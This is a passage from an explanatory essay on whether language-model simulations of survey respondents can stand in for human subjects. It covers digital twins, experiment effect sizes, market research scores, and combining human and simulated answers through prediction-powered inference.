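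Some of this success came from answers already in the interview. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely duplicated interview questions, but participants had still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and given a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. If someone mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. This is a legitimate way to predict answers, but it will help less with questions unrelated to anything the person talked about.

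In the economic games, participants decided how much real money to share or entrust to others. However much background information the simulations had, they did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. They leaned more than real participants did towards the choices that would earn the player the most money. People may describe their values sincerely in an interview and still act differently when money is involved.

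Other researchers are much less positive about digital twins. Gupta (2026) reported in the *Science News* article *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modeled on. Peng and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins' and humans' responses was 0.20, which accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

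The two teams measured accuracy differently. Giving the most popular answer can raise a model's percentage of correct answers, but its correlation rises only if it predicts how respondents differ from one another. This explains only part of the contrast, since Park's team also estimated a correlation of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers. Their simulations benefited from a newer model and background information closely related to many of the questions, while Peng's team tested its twins across a wide range of separate studies.

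Park's team also repeated some of Peng's tests. A simulation given only a participant's demographic traits agreed with that participant 61% of the time, but agreed 75% of the time with a generic simulation given no information about the person. Adding the interview and survey reversed the pattern, with 73% agreement with the person and 64% with the generic simulation. So twins need not fail as they did in Peng's study, but a demographic profile contains far too little information to produce one.

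This matters for silicon samples in general, because most researchers who use them have only demographic traits to work with. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, compared simulated and human answers to 42 European Social Survey questions in 30 countries. The simulated answers matched overall results moderately, depending on the question, but their match with individuals' answers was negligible under every condition and no better in countries where the overall results matched well.

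### The effects of experiments

An experimenter may not need a simulation to predict anyone's exact answer. If the simulation is too positive about everything, for example, that bias may cancel out when the experimenter compares a treated group with an untreated one.

Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict the results of 70 survey experiments in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). The experiments used nationally representative American samples, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects in total. GPT-4 simulated how a varied sample of Americans would respond to the material in each experiment. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

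GPT-4 may have seen the published results during training, so Hewitt's team separately analyzed studies that were still unpublished when its training ended, whose results it could not have memorized. The correlation for these was 0.90. This is the strongest evidence so far that researchers can learn something about an experiment by simulating it before they run it.

But a correlation measures whether larger predictions go with larger real effects, not whether the predictions are the right size. If every predicted effect were five times too large, the correlation would still be perfect. In Park's five experiments, the effects simulated with interviews and surveys correlated with the real ones at 0.92, but they were typically 4.9 times too large. With demographic traits alone, they were 8.2 times too large.

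Part of the problem is that simulated people's answers are too alike. Researchers usually measure an effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. When the answers vary too little, the same difference in averages produces a larger *d*.

Such errors could leave a real study with too few participants. Researchers often use an expected effect to decide how many people to recruit, and the required number grows rapidly as the effect shrinks. If the true effect is 0.2 but a simulation inflates it 4.9 times, to 0.98, researchers using the usual formula would recruit about 17 people per group when they need about 390, and would probably miss the effect.

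A simulation can also produce an effect where people show none. In one of Park's experiments, the human result was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Simulations based on demographic traits produced a significant positive effect, and those based on survey answers produced a significant negative one. Only the simulations that included the interview matched the human result. A researcher who relied on either of the first two methods would have reported a false discovery, though five experiments are too few to show how often this happens.

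### What a 90% score means in market research

Companies use simulated respondents differently, often to learn which of several product ideas people like best. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, report one of the most favorable results in this field. The team, from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. The team gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product descriptions and had them answer as consumers with particular demographic traits.

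The headline result is that the simulation reached 90% of human test–retest reliability. This figure is a ratio of two correlations, not the share of people's answers that the simulation predicted correctly. The researchers randomly split the real respondents to each survey into two halves, rather than surveying anyone twice, and measured how strongly the products' average ratings in one half correlated with those in the other. They used this correlation as a ceiling, since a simulation can hardly be expected to match a group of people better than another group from the same population would. They then divided the correlation between simulated and human averages by the ceiling. If the two human halves correlated at 0.70, for example, a simulation that correlated with humans at 0.63 would score 90%.

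The score therefore measures how well the simulation ranks products, which is useful for a company choosing which ideas to develop. The result is more impressive because the real differences were small, with an average rating of 4.0 across products and most products within about 0.1 of it. A conventional machine-learning model, trained on half of the surveys and tested on the rest, reached 65%, compared with 88% for the language model.

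Maier and colleagues did not test whether the simulation could predict an individual customer's rating, or check whether customers later bought anything. The simulated averages were much more spread out than the real ones because the models rated less attractive products too low. The result covers one type of product in one country, so it provides little evidence about political or moral opinions.

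Estimating the size of a market with simulated respondents is harder than ranking products. Morris and Leff's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, written for Verasight, compared simulated answers about coffee with a nationally representative survey. The simulated answers were off by an average of 19.8 percentage points on brand awareness, usage and demand, and greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee.

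### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they tried to predict, though topic matters too. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that persona prompting suits some types of question better than others, and works particularly well for groups whose views are close to the majority's. This fits the weak results for minorities in the Pew and Ratto studies. It is also a problem for researchers who hope to use silicon samples to study people who are hard to reach with ordinary surveys.

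Information in the prompt helps only if it is related to the question, as in ordinary statistical methods. Researchers can easily forget this when a model produces a convincing character from a few demographic facts. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) added such facts to prompts for two small open-weight models and compared the answers with those of Americans in the World Values Survey. The added facts did not consistently improve the match. Most answers barely changed, but a few changed a lot.

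More information about respondents does not always make simulations much more accurate. When Park's team randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But when the Colgate-Palmolive study left out demographic traits, the score for ranking products dropped from 92% to 50%. Gemini gave nearly every product a high rating. Real consumers also gave high ratings, so the spread of ratings looked more realistic than before, and a researcher who checked only the spread would have chosen the worse simulation.

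The way a researcher asks for an answer can matter as much. When Maier's team asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models usually gave a 3, while real consumers mostly chose 4 or 5. The team then had the models write a reaction in a sentence or two, and used a second program to compare this text with sample statements for each point on the scale. With GPT-4o and the same products, the similarity between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Some poor results in other studies may therefore reflect the response format more than the model's ability.

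Small changes to a prompt matter too, as Ye's team found when it altered only the layout. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the order of the answer options also changed how simulated people behaved. The order can also affect human answers, but a model may not react to it in the same way.

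## How have researchers responded, and what should simulated people be used for?

Most researchers debating simulated respondents cite Bail's essay only in passing, as a survey of generative AI's promise and risks. No one seems to have rebutted it directly.

By about mid-2024, 69 publications had cited Bail's essay, according to the research database Dimensions. One of them came out in April, a month before PNAS published the essay, so the total probably includes citations of the 2023 draft. That count is now more than two years out of date.

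Later authors have used the essay for different purposes. Wei and Zhu's *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) cites it to show that generative models increasingly shape debates about research methods. Argyle, Busby and Gubler's *AI All The Way Down* cites it for the "costs and benefits" of outsourcing research to AI. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), the psychologist M. J. Crockett lists Bail among the optimists but also cites the essay in support of open-source models, both of which are fair readings.

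Bail has continued to speak on the subject, including at the National Academies and in a June 2024 talk in Toronto under the essay's title. His March 2026 talk at Virginia Tech was titled "Can Generative AI Enrich Social Science?" The new title is weak evidence of a change of mind, because although "enrich" may suggest an addition to existing methods, Bail had doubted from the start that simulations would soon replace surveys.

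Social scientists' everyday uses of AI differ from those at issue in the debate over simulated people. In *Generative AI in Sociological Research*, Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 433 people who had recently published in 50 sociology journals. Most expected the tools to improve, but they were divided over whether the effect on the field would be good. Sociologists who use generative AI typically use it to write text or to write and debug code, the kind of help Bail discussed in the draft. Alvero and colleagues submitted their article in August 2025, so the results may understate current use. In *Notes on the Future of Quantitative Social Science*, Alexander (2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, became especially popular the following winter.

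### The case for simulated people

Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, identify five problems. Simulated people vary too little (diversity), misrepresent some groups (bias), tend to say what the user seems to want (sycophancy), may reach humanlike answers by processes unlike human thought (alienness), and may fail in situations unlike those in their training text (generalization). Anthis and colleagues consider all five tractable. Their ambitious goal is to produce accurate, verifiable data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects.

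There is some support for this optimism. Researchers can detect bias and lack of variety by comparing simulated answers with human ones, so they can tell whether a new method helps. Park's team made its simulations less generic by adding interviews. Generalization is harder, because researchers are most tempted to use simulations where they have no human answers to check them against. Anthis's team reviewed 53 studies that compared models with human subjects. According to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, only one of these, the study of 70 experiments by Hewitt's team, compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human forecasts.

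How a simulation should behave also depends on what the researcher wants it for. In the blog post *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote that she would want an AI agent to be more rational than she is when it negotiates for her, while a company studying its customers would prefer realism. A model that always makes the most profitable choice in an economic game may therefore work well as an agent but be unsuitable as a research subject.

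Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Simulating Subjects*, see a chance to study people whom researchers cannot easily reach. They suggest a strategy known as "validate-then-simulate": if a simulation matches human subjects in one setting, researchers might use it in a related setting where human data is unavailable. Researchers could explore past attitudes, or repeat a study as risky as the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners.

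Hullman and colleagues object that success in one setting does not guarantee success in the next. They draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues to argue that simulated answers can safely replace human ones only under strict conditions. The scenarios must not appear in the model's training text, or the model may seem more accurate than it is. The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. As in text coding, errors that differ between two groups can make the groups appear to differ when they do not, even if the model is accurate overall.

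Researchers can avoid contamination from training text by using a model whose training data is public, or by testing a model on material written after its training ended. They can also list every version of a scenario that interests them, such as every combination of budgets and player numbers in an economic game, and collect human answers for a random selection. Comparing these with the model's answers shows how accurate the model is across the whole list, even if it has memorized some of the versions. It is much harder to show that the remaining errors are unrelated to the research question, because a researcher with enough human data to prove that would hardly need the simulation.

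### Simulated pilots

A safer strategy is to simulate many possible studies and then run the most promising ones with people. Hullman's team calls this "simulate-then-validate," a term from Kozlowski and Evans, and it resembles the pre-testing that Bail recommended. In an article featuring Anthis, Stanford University (2025) lists pilot studies, testing assumptions, and estimating the best sample size among the uses of simulation. Using simulations to estimate sample size is risky, given how much they inflated effects in Park's experiments.

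Simulated pilots can also make too many bad ideas look promising. Cui and colleagues simulated 156 published experiments. According to a summary by Hullman and colleagues, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in humans, depending on the model. But they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans.

Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work. At those rates, simulated pilots would give significant results for about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones. About one in ten of the ideas with significant results would work, which is no better than choosing at random. This example is pessimistic, because both rates are maximums and may come from different models, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Still, a significant result in a simulation is a poor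 reason to run a study.

Ranking ideas by the size of their predicted effects should work better, because predicted and real effects correlated strongly in the study by Hewitt's team. It may help least with some of sociology's central subjects. In the simulations by Cui's team, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

### Forecast or measurement?

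Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. An election forecast predicts votes that officials will eventually count. The share of likely voters who would choose a candidate today is less definite, because nobody will ever count it. Recht sees nothing wrong with using a model without interviewing anyone if the only aim is to predict the result. Some experts already forecast elections from economic growth and presidential approval, and pollsters use statistical models to correct for the people who do not respond.

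Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, accepts that language models predict well. Hewitt's team published its research in *Nature* in August 2026, and in October Eva Vivalt reported that models had predicted the results of recent preregistered economics trials with surprising accuracy. Recht thinks the academic disagreement is about measurement and what the simulated answers mean. A "person with demographics" is a strange thing to simulate, since real people who share an age and a job still disagree.

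Human polls are imperfect measurements too. When Pew found that simulated and human answers differed, Recht asked which were right, and whether anyone should trust an online survey panel. This is a good defense of simulation up to a point, but even a flawed panel gathers new information. If a scandal breaks after a model's training ends, some panel members will change their answers. The simulated answers will not change unless someone gives the model information about the scandal, and even then the model can only predict how people reacted.

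### Who checks the results?

Crockett mainly objects to handing scientific judgment to automated systems and the companies that control them. Researchers who treat a model as neutral may overlook whose views it reflects. They may also drift towards questions the tools can answer and mistake these for the only ones worth asking. Funding from technology companies can push them towards the same questions.

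Crockett does not reject automation; their lab uses machine learning to study public discussion on social media. Crockett recommends tools for specific scientific tasks, open-source models, and continued investment in qualitative research. Open models would address the secrecy that also worried Bail, but they would not stop researchers from favoring questions that suit a model.

One possible reply to Crockett's objection is that cheaper research would let more people ask questions. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) argue in *The Mixed Subjects Design* that combining human subjects with model predictions could reduce inequality in access to costly evidence. A scholar with a small budget could then study questions that only richer universities can now afford to study. This answers part of the objection, as long as scholars still decide for themselves what to ask and whether to believe the answer.

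Argyle, Busby and Gubler helped introduce silicon samples in 2023, but they now mainly urge caution. They said so directly in a May 2026 draft, *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The current version, from June and retitled *AI All The Way Down*, has a slightly more balanced abstract but is still mostly about what can go wrong.

The title refers to a joke in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on forever. Argyle and colleagues imagine AI choosing a research question, simulating the data, writing the paper and reviewing it. The paper is then used to train the next model, and it is no longer clear where evidence from real people enters the process.

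They also point out that social scientists have no agreed way to judge AI output, whereas everyone knows what it means for a calculator to be right. A researcher judging whether a simulated discussion partner is realistic might examine its vocabulary, how often it agrees, or whether participants can tell it from a human. Argyle and colleagues think scholars disagree about silicon samples partly because they have different ideas of what a simulation must get right about people, a difference that better statistics cannot settle.

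They advise choosing a standard for each use of AI, defending it publicly and testing the output against it. Like Cummins's method, this can require new human data, which would be more useful if it also contributed directly to the final result.

### Combining human and simulated answers

A mixed subjects design uses human data in this way, by applying a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Bail's National Academies slides had already cited a 2024 preprint by Austin van Loon and colleagues on blending simulation and human experiments. Van Loon then developed the mixed subjects design with David Broska and Michael Howes.

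The researcher surveys a random sample of people and has a model predict the same people's answers. The model also predicts answers for a much larger group from the same population, about whom the researcher has only background information such as age and education. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*estimate = model's average for the large group + average of (human answer − model's answer) in the human sample*

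Suppose a model predicts that 62% of 100,000 people support a policy. The researcher also surveys 1,000 people chosen at random. The model predicts that 61% of them support the policy, but 53% actually do, so it overestimates support by 8 points. Subtracting those 8 points from 62% gives a combined estimate of 54%.

The human answers correct the model's bias. If the model overstated everyone's support by another 10 points, it would predict 72% for the large group, but the gap would grow to −18 points and the estimate would still be 54%. Without the human answers, the original simulation would give 62%, with a margin of error of only about 0.3 points because it covers so many people. Van Loon has warned of this "false precision," according to Harvard University's announcement of an April 2026 talk, *Using LLMs as a Source of Behavioral Data* (2026).

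The combined estimate is also one point higher than the 53% from the human survey, because it corrects for who happened to be surveyed. The model predicted slightly less support among the 1,000 people than among the 100,000, which suggests that the survey included, by chance, too few of the kinds of people who support the policy.

This makes the estimate more precise only if people whom the model expects to support the policy are more likely to support it. The gap between human and predicted answers then varies less from person to person than the human answers do, so a sample of 1,000 can estimate the average gap more precisely. If the model's answers are unrelated to people's real views, the extra point is noise and makes the estimate less precise. If the model gives everyone the same answer, its two averages cancel out and the researcher is left with the human result.

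A refined version protects against a useless model by adding only a fraction of the one-point difference between the model's two averages to the human result of 53%. The researcher calculates the best fraction from the data, and it is close to zero when the model provides no useful information.

The possible gain depends on R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. Wei and Zhu show that, with well-scaled predictions and a very large second group, *n* human respondents provide about as much precision as *n* / (1 − R²) would without the model. If R² is 0.10, 1,000 people provide about as much precision as 1,111 would without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) turns this into a rule for planning a study, by which an R² of 0.10 reduces the number of human respondents needed by about 10%.

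Peng's team found an average correlation of 0.20 for digital twins. That gives an R² of only 0.04, so 1,000 people would be worth about 1,040. Park's team estimated a correlation of 0.64 on some survey questions, which would make 1,000 people worth nearly 1,700. But a researcher who relied on Park's interviews would need to spend about two hours interviewing each person in the large group, and it would be much cheaper to ask them the survey question.

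Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman's team reports that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and the result was equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one about opinions and one about health. They used records of more than three million people from the American Community Survey as the large group. When they estimated averages, the best language models increased the effective number of respondents by less than 3%, which is equivalent to about 100 extra interviews for the opinion survey's 3,544 respondents.

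Conventional statistical models did better, with average gains of about 7–12%, but they must be trained on earlier human answers. Language models may therefore be most useful for new questions. For example, GPT-5-mini predicted people's self-rated health about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 human answers. Wei and Zhu used relatively small language models, so stronger ones might do better, though they would still have only basic background information to work with.

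Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human answers to correct a model would be just as happy using those answers alone. For many studies, they probably would. But adding the model's predictions can be worthwhile even for a gain of a few percent when interviews are expensive and predictions cost almost nothing. Hullman's team sees a stronger case for adding them in high-stakes research on a tight budget, such as tests of health interventions.

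The method cannot correct for bias in the human survey itself. If supporters of a policy are less willing to answer, the human sample will understate support, and the correction will carry that error into the final estimate.

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends the approach to randomized experiments. Researchers measure the outcome for some participants and have a model predict it for all of them. If they follow the required design, the estimated average effect is unbiased even in a small study. Van Loon and Kanopka also provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between human data and predictions. If a model predicts people poorly, spending the whole budget on human data may be best.
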